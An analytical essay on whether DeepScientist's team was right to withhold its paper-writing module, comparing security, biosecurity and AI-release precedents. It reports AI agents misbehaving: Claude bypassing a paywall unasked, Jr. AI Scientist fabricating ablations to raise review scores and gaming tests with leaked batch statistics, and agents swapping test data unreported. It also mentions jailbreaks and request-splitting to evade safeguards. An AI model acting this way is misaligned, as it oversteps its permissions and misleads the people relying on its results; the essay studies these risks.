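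The result is reassuring about blunt requests to those three models, but it covers little else. The test involved only viruses, although the ethics statement also names toxins as a danger. All three models came from large companies that train their models to refuse such requests. A user who has the agent's code can connect it to an open-weight model instead, including one retrained to stop refusing.

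A user can also hide the purpose of a request. *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "divide and conquer" approach, in which the user asks for several harmless-looking components that together do harm. It also warns of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to bypass its safety measures. A discovery loop makes the purpose easier to hide because it needs only a starting program and a score to improve. Suppose a user supplies a program that disguises software and asks for a version that fewer antivirus tools detect. Security researchers do similar experiments to improve those tools, so the base model might treat the request as ordinary research. The virus test doesn't show whether the model would refuse.

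Tang and colleagues argue more broadly that developers should put safeguards ahead of greater autonomy. They divide an agent into five modules (the base model, planning, action, external tools, and memory and knowledge) and look for weaknesses in each. For example, the planning module may fail to account for long-term dangers, and an agent that designs chemical compounds may lack the knowledge to check whether they are toxic. An innocent request can therefore lead to harm. Writing isn't one of the five modules and comes up mainly as an information risk, since language models can generate malicious medical papers that corrupt the databases other biomedical software relies on.

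The proposed safeguards include training and licensing for users and developers, regular audits of usage logs, and oversight of the tools an agent can operate. The supervision rule in DeepScientist's planned licence was a weak version of the first safeguard. The DeepScientist team could have audited usage logs only for the hosted service.

An earlier version of the paper, *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024), recommends shifting the emphasis from "output safety" to "behavioral safety", which means judging the actions an agent takes as well as what it produces. By that standard, withholding a writing module is a narrow measure, because it blocks one kind of output and leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

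The argument is only a limited criticism of DeepScientist. Tang and colleagues reason about possible harms but don't measure how often they occur. Many of their examples involve agents that control laboratory equipment, whereas DeepScientist only runs programs. Weng and colleagues consider its success rate too low for expensive experiments such as drug synthesis, and recommend it for tasks that give quick feedback. Malware is therefore a more realistic worry than biological harm, since a new program costs little to test.

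### Faster AI development

All three of DeepScientist's tasks were problems in AI. In a separate one-week experiment, the team varied the number of GPUs. The smallest set-ups produced nothing that beat the existing methods, four GPUs produced one success, and 16 GPUs produced 11. The counts are small, but they suggest that a discovery loop can turn extra computing power into better AI methods without writing any papers.

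Some researchers consider this kind of automation dangerous in itself. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Cundy and colleagues (2025) start from a limit that international scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They propose four minimum safeguards for developers whose agents greatly speed up AI research, including quickly telling their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that result. DeepScientist's original runs had three human supervisors, so they may have stayed within the suggested limit, but someone who runs the same loop without supervision might not.

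The best evidence on how much AI can speed up AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

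METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

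Doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training, but growth in that computing power has not sped up. Cotra therefore estimates that algorithmic discoveries must come two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. With the same computing power for experiments, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra settles on roughly ten times as much, because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

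The same formula suggests a limit on what a public discovery loop can do. If a university group used DeepScientist to double its research labour but got no more GPUs, it would make discoveries only about 41% faster. Publishing a loop is probably most dangerous when the user already has a lot of computing power, but a company in that position can usually build its own.

#### What Anthropic withheld

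Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the removed material. METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow further gains.

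Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but withheld knowledge about how discovery works, which is nearly the reverse of the DeepScientist team's choice.

The contrast doesn't prove that either was wrong. Anthropic competes with the developers it didn't want to help, so it would have had a commercial reason to withhold the information even if sharing it were harmless. It also had more to reveal. DeepScientist improves methods that are already public and depends on base models from companies like Anthropic, so publishing its loop would probably teach a leading developer little.

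Both kinds of withholding make outside checks harder. Bot Mutiny notes that readers can't verify METR's central conclusion, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that fewer redactions would have been preferable, but accepts them as necessary for the report to be published at all.

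Anthropic treats faster discovery as a safety matter as well as a commercial one. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when research progresses at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to it, and AI plausibly explains the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

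### Agents that act outside their limits

DeepScientist's coding agent has full permissions inside its workspace. It can read the whole code repository, change files, run programs and search the internet. The team sensibly kept the agent in a separate container (a walled-off software environment), but a user who downloads the code can remove the container.

Agents sometimes exceed their instructions during research. Bot Mutiny reports a case that Anthropic disclosed, in which Claude was working on an internal statistics project and bypassed a paywall to get vote counts from the US state of Georgia. Nobody had asked it to. Anthropic said that Claude did not access individual voters' records. This happened while Claude was obtaining data, which a research agent would do long before it drafted a paper. METR has also investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging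 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A writing agent can work with much narrower permissions than an agent that runs experiments, since it mainly reads results, looks up references and edits a draft. DeepScientist's withheld stage also ran follow-up experiments, so withholding it would have removed a little of the risk that comes with broader permissions. But the agents that run for weeks were in the part the team meant to publish.

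Developers can also restrict the coding agent. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent whose coding component could read and write files but not run programs. When the component finished editing, separate software ran one specified script. This limits what the component can do by itself, although the script could still contain harmful code.

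### Where the errors in bad papers come from

The DeepScientist team wanted to reduce the risk of unreliable papers, so it matters which part of an agent makes them unreliable. The Jr. AI Scientist report is unusually useful for answering this because the agent's developers compared its papers with the code and results behind them. The agent, from the University of Tokyo, starts with one published paper and its code, looks for an improvement, runs ablations and writes a new paper.

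The team generated 18 papers, six from each of three starting papers, and chose the best of each six for close inspection. It also recorded problems that had come up during development. Sorted by stage, the main failures were:

| Failure | Stage | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| False gains | Experiments | Code that made the test unfair |
| Gains that may be luck | Experiments | Repeated changes until a score beat the old method |
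| Invented experiments | Writing | Criticism from an AI reviewer, or too little information about the real results |
| Irrelevant citations | Literature search and writing | The agent relied on abstracts |
| Non-existent references | Writing | The agent edited the reference list during revision |
| Misread results | Writing | Plausible explanations without evidence |
| Unclear methods | Experiments and writing | Repeated changes made the code hard to describe |
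| Higher scores for fabrication | Self-review | The AI reviewer saw only the manuscript |

#### Errors from the experiments

The best example of a false gain involved software that has to tell familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. The standard test processes images in batches, each containing only one of the two kinds. Jr. AI Scientist often added a step that adjusted each image's score using statistics from the rest of its batch. Those statistics differed between familiar and unfamiliar batches, so the adjustment leaked information about the answer and raised the test result without improving the method.

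A writing module that reported that gain accurately would still have produced a wrong paper, and so would a human user who trusted the score. Miyai and colleagues say an expert would spot the mistake immediately, and they expect such mistakes to continue as coding agents improve. Removing the writing module helps in this case only if the person who takes over the writing also checks the code. Luo and colleagues found similar hidden errors when other agents replaced their test data without reporting it.

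Developers can try to catch these errors inside the discovery loop. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with an auditor that examines each result before the system learns from it. The auditor discards a result if the solution is trivial, does the wrong task or gets its score by exploiting the test. If the code is valid but doesn't match the original idea, the auditor rewrites the idea's description to fit what the code does. These checks matter even if nobody writes a paper, because a false success would otherwise steer the loop towards more ideas of the same kind.

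#### Errors from the writing

The clearest failure of the writing stage was inventing experiments. When an AI reviewer noted that a draft had too few ablations, the writing agent often made some up, and the draft's review score rose. The reviewer could not detect the fabrication because it had no access to the experiment records.

The developers told the agent not to invent data, but that wasn't enough. Giving it a structured summary of the real experiments, with details of each setting and outcome, helped more. Even then, at least two of the three selected papers described minor experiments that never took place. The fabrications tended to be in analyses and ablations rather than in the main results, where readers would be more likely to notice a fabrication.

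The agent correctly cited papers from the starting paper's reference list, but it sometimes cited newly found papers where they were irrelevant because it had only their abstracts. It also exaggerated what figures showed and gave groundless explanations for why a method had worked.

Optimizing for review scores made these problems worse. In one group of six papers, the developers chose a paper that an AI reviewer had scored at 6, although others had scored 6.25 and 6.50. Those higher-scoring papers contained more false numbers and claims, and an agent that kept the highest-scoring draft would have kept one of them.

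The writing stage produced more kinds of failure than the experiments did, which supports the DeepScientist team's concern. But Miyai and colleagues didn't count how often each error occurred across all 18 papers. They also checked the code when choosing the three papers to inspect, so they were less likely to pick papers with invalid experiments. The report therefore shows that both stages produce serious errors, but not which produces more.

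### The case for the team's choice

If withholding a writing module works, it does so by making some users give up before they have a paper, since it doesn't correct errors at any stage. When users give up, neither false gains from the experiments nor invented ablations spread through a paper. The policy could therefore reduce bad papers even if most of their errors came from the discovery loop. Knowing where the errors arise matters more for users who write the paper some other way.

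The team withheld the writing module only to protect the academic record, and planned other safeguards against dangerous research. It would be unfair to criticise the decision to withhold it for failing to stop malware.

The decision to withhold a component depends on its benefits as well as its risks, so a developer should not automatically withhold the most dangerous one. Weng and colleagues judged that the discovery loop could speed up progress enough to justify its dangers. The writing module offered much smaller benefits, so a smaller risk could justify withholding it. Other public research agents also weaken the case for withholding the loop, as other writing tools do for the module.

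*Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* supports this way of thinking. It recommends deciding which research tasks people should and should not automate, for example when a laboratory considers using an agent or a journal writes guidelines. It also acknowledges that people will resist limits that slow research. The DeepScientist team made such a decision without estimating the risks or benefits on either side.

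The ethics statement also didn't discuss faster AI development, and it addressed agents exceeding their limits only indirectly, through the supervision rule. Those gaps were easier to defend in September 2025, just before the acceleration METR measured. A team making the same decision now would have more reason to explain why it considers the discovery loop safe to publish.

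## What happened when security researchers and biologists withheld details?

DeepScientist had many precedents for publishing one part of its work and withholding another. Security researchers have argued for decades about how much to reveal about software flaws, and virologists had a similar argument about bird flu in 2011 and 2012. Few of these restrictions kept anything secret for more than a few months, but some were still worthwhile, mainly because people used the time to repair whatever was at risk.

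| Case | Withheld | Made public | How long the restriction held |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATAN, 1995 | Nothing | A scanner that finds weaknesses, with advice on fixing them | No restriction |
| Coordinated disclosure | Details of a flaw, and sometimes attack code for longer | The fix, then the details | Usually weeks or months |
| Metasploit, from 2003 | Nothing | Working attack code | No restriction |
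| Cobalt Strike, from 2012 | The software, from buyers who fail vetting | Its existence and purpose | Criminals used pirated copies for years |
| PHP flaws, 2026 | All details until the fix was ready | Fixes and advisories | Nearly eight weeks |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–2012 | The methods, for a time | Both papers in full | Four to six months |
| Cryptography findings, 2026 | Methods and dates of discovery | The existence of the weaknesses | Still in force in early December 2026 |

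### A scanner called SATAN

In March 1995 two security specialists, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, described SATAN (Security Administrator's Tool for Analyzing Networks), a program that checked networked computers for weaknesses. They explained in *What SATAN Is* (1995) that it reported common problems without exploiting them and included a tutorial on how to fix each one. But it could also scan other people's computers, so an intruder could use its report to find ways in.

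Many security experts were outraged that Farmer planned to put SATAN on the internet for anyone to download. The Los Angeles Times' *Technology & Telecommunications* reported that his employer, Silicon Graphics, came under considerable pressure to discipline him and fired him. O'Reilly, which published a book about SATAN, recalls that one newspaper compared the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5000 addresses". Farmer argued that the program would force system managers to fix flaws they already knew about.

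Every flaw SATAN looked for was already in print, as The Independent noted, but the information was hard to find and put together, and in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to look. Automatic scanners were not new either. Christopher Klaus pointed out, in a post that *Summary* reproduces, that his rival program, Internet Security Scanner, had been online for two years. The marginal risk of SATAN was therefore mostly that it made an existing kind of attack easier for less skilled people.

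Farmer and Venema released SATAN in April 1995. About a week later, Potter (1995), in *Re: SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, joked with other members of a security mailing list that the internet had survived. This is weak evidence that the release did little harm, since a week is short and a careful intruder leaves few traces. Route Fifty's *Dan Farmer* (2005) credits SATAN with getting administrators to think about network security, which few had done before.

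In December 1996, after SATAN's release, Farmer published a survey of about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers. He reported that about 65% of them still had potentially serious weaknesses. Nobody had done a comparable survey before the release, so it is impossible to tell whether SATAN had made sites more or less secure.

### Fixes first, attack code later

Most security researchers now follow some form of coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a patch that fixes the flaw, and then publishes. Many also hold back working attack code for a while after the patch comes out. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a patch. Since 2021, if the maker meets that deadline, the team has waited up to 30 more days before publishing technical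 details so that users can install the patch.

A short delay in releasing details can be valuable. Suppose a flaw affects a million servers, and half of those still vulnerable are patched each week. If attack code comes out on the same day as the patch, all one million servers are exposed to it. If it comes out four weeks later, only 62,500 are. The delay reduces the number of targets by 94%, even though the code still becomes public.

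Security researchers set a deadline for publishing a flaw because software makers may otherwise delay fixing it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that public disclosure made a maker almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The threat of disclosure may produce much of the same effect.

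Publication also brings attacks forward. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) analysed over 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 organisations. It compared flaws disclosed to everyone at once with flaws disclosed first to the maker and a limited group of defenders. With full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but the total number of attacks was about the same. The two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the view that withholding details mostly delays attacks.

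Patches can alert attackers to flaws. In an earlier study, *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that attacks surged after the release of a patch for a previously unknown flaw, then died down. A software maker can't avoid this, because attackers can study the patch as soon as users get it.

How long a withheld flaw stays secret depends on how soon someone else finds it. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) estimated in *Taking Stock* that other people independently find 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. RAND researchers estimated 5.7% that same year, based on a private collection of about 200 flaws. Both estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching, and AI systems have probably made rediscovery much faster.

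### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Two widely used security tools show the effects of releasing attack code openly and of selling it only to approved buyers. In 2003, the security researcher H. D. Moore started Metasploit, an open-source library of attack modules that each exploit a particular flaw. Its supporters argue that criminals already have such code and that defenders need it too, because administrators can test a patch by safely attacking the system instead of taking the maker's word that it works.

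Flaws with public attack code are more likely to be used in real attacks. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2021) built the *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* to estimate which flaws attackers will use, and found that the availability of such code was one of the most useful predictors. This doesn't show that the code caused the attacks, because people write attack code for flaws that are serious, easy to exploit and present in popular software, and criminals prefer those flaws for the same reasons.

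By contrast, Cobalt Strike's current owner, Fortra, sells the program only to buyers it has vetted. Security teams use it to imitate an intruder who has already got into a network. Criminals pirated it anyway, and by the early 2020s it was a standard tool of ransomware gangs, which lock up an organisation's files and demand payment. In 2023 Microsoft linked pirated copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

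The restriction helped in a different way, by making unauthorised copies illegal. In 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare security group to disrupt the servers that ran them. The next year an international police operation flagged 690 internet addresses connected with criminal use of the program, and service providers took down 593 of them. Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years. That figure comes from the program's seller, and some gangs may have switched to free alternatives. Still, this kind of legal action over copying would have been impossible under a permissive open-source licence such as the one DeepScientist adopted in 2026.

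### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. In August 2026 researchers privately reported a critical flaw in it that let an attacker take over a server without a password. A second critical flaw was due for disclosure at the same time, and the pair became known as PHP2Shell.

Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, gives a timeline for the first flaw. The PHP team opened a private advisory on 27 August, proposed a fix on 25 September, and finished it on 18 October. The fix changed 390 files. On 20 October, an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News revealed that the flaws existed. The post came down, but screenshots had already reached social media, and a security company, watchTowr, publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The PHP team brought its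 release forward by a day and published the patches on 21 October.

The details therefore stayed secret for nearly eight weeks, and defenders lost only about one day of planned preparation to the leak. The leak also helped them, because British and EU security agencies used the time before the patch to tell organisations to get ready (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). But partial information also misled people. Daubois found that the most repeated emergency advice applied to only one of the two flaws, and that every write-up he read omitted the measure that the official advisory listed first for the other.

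The secrecy may not have kept attackers out even before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the patches and three days before the Hacker News post. Either the details had leaked privately or someone had found the flaws independently. Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) adds that a small team of maintainers had known about one problem for two years. Secrecy did little good during that period because nobody was using the time to finish a repair.

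Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that attack attempts became widespread shortly after the patches came out, the same pattern Arora and colleagues had found two decades earlier. The amount of damage they did is less clear. In early November Ferreira described the attack code as ravaging servers, but by December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. Even if the damage was small, that could be because the warnings worked, and no one can test what would have happened without them.

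### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people and spreads very poorly between them, but around 60% of those with confirmed infections up to 2011 had died. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. The US government, which had helped fund both projects, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers.

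In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board reasoned that a deliberate or accidental release might start a pandemic, so even a small increase in that risk mattered a great deal. It also thought that publishing only the conclusions would keep most of the benefit, since the finding that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals was enough to justify better surveillance and more work on vaccines. Scientists and health officials who needed the full text would get it privately.

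This last part of the plan was very hard to carry out. Someone had to decide who qualified, in every country with H5N1 outbreaks, and who would be responsible if a copy leaked. Hundreds of people might have had a good reason to ask for the text, and it is hard to keep a secret among that many. Members of the public could also use US freedom-of-information rules to request documents held by a federal agency. US export controls exempt basic research that is openly published, so withholding the methods could have made it illegal to send them to some foreign scientists. Countries that had supplied virus samples also expected to see the results.

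A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that cutting details from the papers and sharing the removed details privately wasn't practical, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions, and this time supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

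The board gave several reasons for changing its mind. It judged that the information in the revised papers would not immediately enable someone to cause harm. Fouchier had also made clear that the altered virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air, contrary to what many people had assumed. New evidence suggested that health officials could use the specific findings to recognise dangerous strains in birds. And the board thought international cooperation on flu depended on sharing information freely. The US government had just adopted a policy for reviewing such research before it produced results.

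Michael Osterholm, a board member, did not accept this account. He complained in a letter to the government that officials had arranged the March meeting to get out of a difficult situation, and that the board had not heard a balanced assessment of the risks. The failure to find a way to share the text privately probably did affect the outcome, because it left the board to choose between publishing everything and denying the details to people who might use them to prevent a pandemic.

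*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence. The methods stayed out of print for four to six months after the first recommendation. They were not fully secret during that time, since Fouchier had described the work at a conference in September 2011 and reviewers had seen the drafts. No misuse of either paper is publicly known. The delay can't explain much of this, because both papers have been available in full since publication.

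In 2013 two papers described what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin but omitted its genetic sequence, because the researchers thought no antitoxin worked against it. When other laboratories could examine the toxin, they found that it was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The researchers had been cautious given what they knew, but withholding the sequence had made it harder for others to discover that the toxin was less dangerous than it seemed.

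### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The most recent case involves AI systems that do research. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies announced that the weaknesses existed but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings. They also consulted the US government on what to disclose and when.

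This is close to what the biosecurity board first wanted for the bird flu papers, which was to publish the conclusions and withhold the methods. It is easier to do here because only two companies and some government agencies need the details. Others, such as banks, don't need to know how an attack works. They can protect themselves by switching to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods that is designed to withstand quantum computers and relies on different mathematics that the weaknesses don't affect.

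The announcement seems to have sped up that work. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to switch their own systems in several years, moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Google and Mozilla also accelerated their plans, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The announcement also had a downside, as the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

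Outsiders have to trust the people who have seen the findings. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports one independent assessment. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had briefed the centre. Anthropic had been much more open in July about two other attacks, which it described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Those attacks did not affect any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk.

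#### Withholding findings or slowing research

The NSA also tried to restrict the research itself. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. He says it was unclear whether all of them complied, but Reuters's sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. They also said the NSA was considering further rules, including security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography research at AI companies and a right to see significant findings first.

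Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the 2012 Turing Award, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that researchers should keep looking for dangerous findings but disclose them carefully, especially when defenders need time to respond. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Goldwasser also doubts that anyone can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a handful of laboratories, so pausing research would not stop adversaries from making it.

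Goldwasser has some commercial interest in the field, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is good. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others could too. If neither had looked, the weaknesses would still have been there, and the first people to find them might not have told anyone. The strongest reply is that a pause could delay theft as well as discovery, because an adversary that can't yet make the discovery might steal it from a company that has. That is a reason for better security around the research and a pause until the security is good enough, but hardly for a permanent stop.

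Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument with approval in their joint statement. If the reports of a pause are right, they were holding back their own research at the time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has separately defended the government's right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Withholding worked best in security because the vulnerabilities could be fixed. A server with the PHP patch is no longer open to that attack, whoever learns about it later, and a bank that has changed its cryptography no longer has to worry about attacks on the old kind. In the earlier example, four weeks of silence removed 94% of the targets. Withholding a writing module for four weeks would leave every journal about as exposed as before, because editors have no one-time patch to install. The weakness in peer review is that a person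 has to read each paper and has limited time to do it.

Editors can make some use of a delay by limiting the number of submissions per author, asking for logs, or training a detector. But these measures put some of the burden on honest authors and need constant upkeep, since a detector that works this year may fail on next year's papers. A developer that withholds a writing module to give journals time should therefore be able to say what the journals will do with it, but the DeepScientist team did not say.

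The other difference is that only a few groups had the bird flu methods and the cryptography findings, and others would have needed rare skills or very capable models to produce them. Because building a paper generator takes no secret knowledge, withholding one can only make generating papers less convenient. Anyone can see what a conference paper looks like by reading a few, and three students wrote SCIgen in 2005 without a language model.

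SATAN is the closest precedent because, like a writing module, it packaged public knowledge in a form that less skilled people could use. But SATAN also helped defenders, since administrators who ran it got a list of weaknesses and instructions for fixing them. A writing module gives editors no comparable help, because running it only produces another paper to review.

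## What happened when AI developers withheld part of a model?

AI developers have withheld model weights, code, training data and a public demo. When outsiders wanted to copy what was withheld, they usually had something close within about six months. Restrictions have lasted longer when the model is very expensive to copy and stays on its developer's servers, neither of which is true of a writing module.

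### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several coherent paragraphs. It had trained four sizes of the model, from 124 million parameters (weights) to about 1.5 billion, but at first published only the smallest. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and fill social media with abuse. OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest in November.

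During the nine months, OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people talking about abusing GPT-2, but no sign that they had written any code to do it. These people also seemed to know little about machine learning. Most of the talk followed the press coverage in February and had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that governments and skilled criminals are much harder to observe, so these findings mainly cover amateurs.

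Outside partners studied the unpublished versions of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from smallest to largest. The largest version scored only slightly higher than the one before it, which made OpenAI more willing to publish it. But a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, using four ideologies as test cases, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda.

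OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, reported that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. That same month, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling published their own replication of the full-size version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to and recommended, as OpenAI had done, and adapted code from Grover, another team's language model. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried.

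Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a copy of GPT-2 and planned to release it, but decided against it after talking to other researchers. The public lost little, because the copy was significantly weaker than the original, as Leahy's *Addendum* to the project acknowledges. The chip company NVIDIA trained a similar model more than five times the size of the largest GPT-2. By the time OpenAI completed its release in November, models larger than GPT-2 were already public. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, because it wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

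#### Was the danger overstated?

Some researchers called OpenAI's original decision to withhold the full model a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, with no rigorous assessment that outsiders could examine. The EFF wanted academics to have the full model.

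Hugh Zhang made the most detailed objection in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). Zhang pointed out that even the samples OpenAI had chosen to showcase were incoherent. In one, a newly discovered unicorn had a single horn in one phrase and four in the next. Zhang thought none of the samples was good enough for a malicious user to use directly.

Zhang also distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but people who know about Photoshop are much harder to fool with a doctored picture. Zhang therefore thought the best defence against a deceptive technology was to make its power widely known. Zhang added that if OpenAI still wanted a delay, it should commit to a release date. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*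 replied that wider access to AI is not always good and questioned the comparison with Photoshop.

Zhang was probably right about GPT-2 but too optimistic about deceptive technologies in general. Reviewers know that AI can write papers, but they still need hours to check whether a particular paper is sound. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses an essay in which Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, looked back on the decision. Clark compared it to the problem investors face when they are right about what will happen but wrong about when. The flood of machine-written text did arrive, but from much more capable models.

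Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's staged release had not been very useful for something so easy to replicate, but might be useful as a precedent.

### Grover and the case for releasing a generator

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a fake-news generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and argued that keeping such models private would leave people defenceless against anyone who built one. Grover could write an article to match a given headline, date and news site. Readers rated its rewrites of propaganda from real websites as more trustworthy than the originals, at 2.42 out of 3 compared with 2.19.

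The argument for releasing Grover was that a model that writes fake news can also learn to recognise it. The team trained several detectors on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human-written ones. A detector based on Grover classified 92% of new articles correctly, while the best detector based on another model classified 73% correctly.

Accuracy also fell below 81% when the articles came from a larger version of Grover than the one behind the detector. This is a good reason to give defenders the largest model, since an attacker may well have trained one of the same size. But releasing a smaller version still helps. A detector trained on only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover did little better than guessing, and adding several thousand from the next size down raised its accuracy to around 78%.

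OpenAI's tests weakened the claim that defenders need the generator. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a model that analyses text but doesn't generate it, was better at detecting GPT-2's writing than a version of GPT-2 of similar size. Their RoBERTa detector was right about 95% of the time. The detector had to be trained on many samples of GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI had published samples from all four versions in May, when it was still withholding the two largest. A developer can therefore help people build detectors without releasing the generator. The samples need to be varied, though, because some detectors trained on text produced with one setting did little better than chance on text produced with another.

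Grover's developers were also more cautious in practice than in their argument. They published the code and the smaller versions, but at first gave the largest only to researchers who applied. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers reported that over 30 teams had received it, but admitted that checking every applicant took a lot of time and that his team had made up the rules on its own. The team dropped the application form in September 2019, partly because other large language models were already public.

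The two policies conflicted. The Grover team held back its own largest model but published the code that the Brown students used to copy the largest model OpenAI was withholding.

### Galactica's three days

Of these cases, Meta's Galactica is the most similar to a writing module. Meta put a demo online in November 2022 and advertised that the model could write scientific papers with references and formulas, according to Silicon Republic. Testers soon got it to produce biased or false text in a convincing academic style, which critics called pseudo-science. Meta took the demo down after three days.

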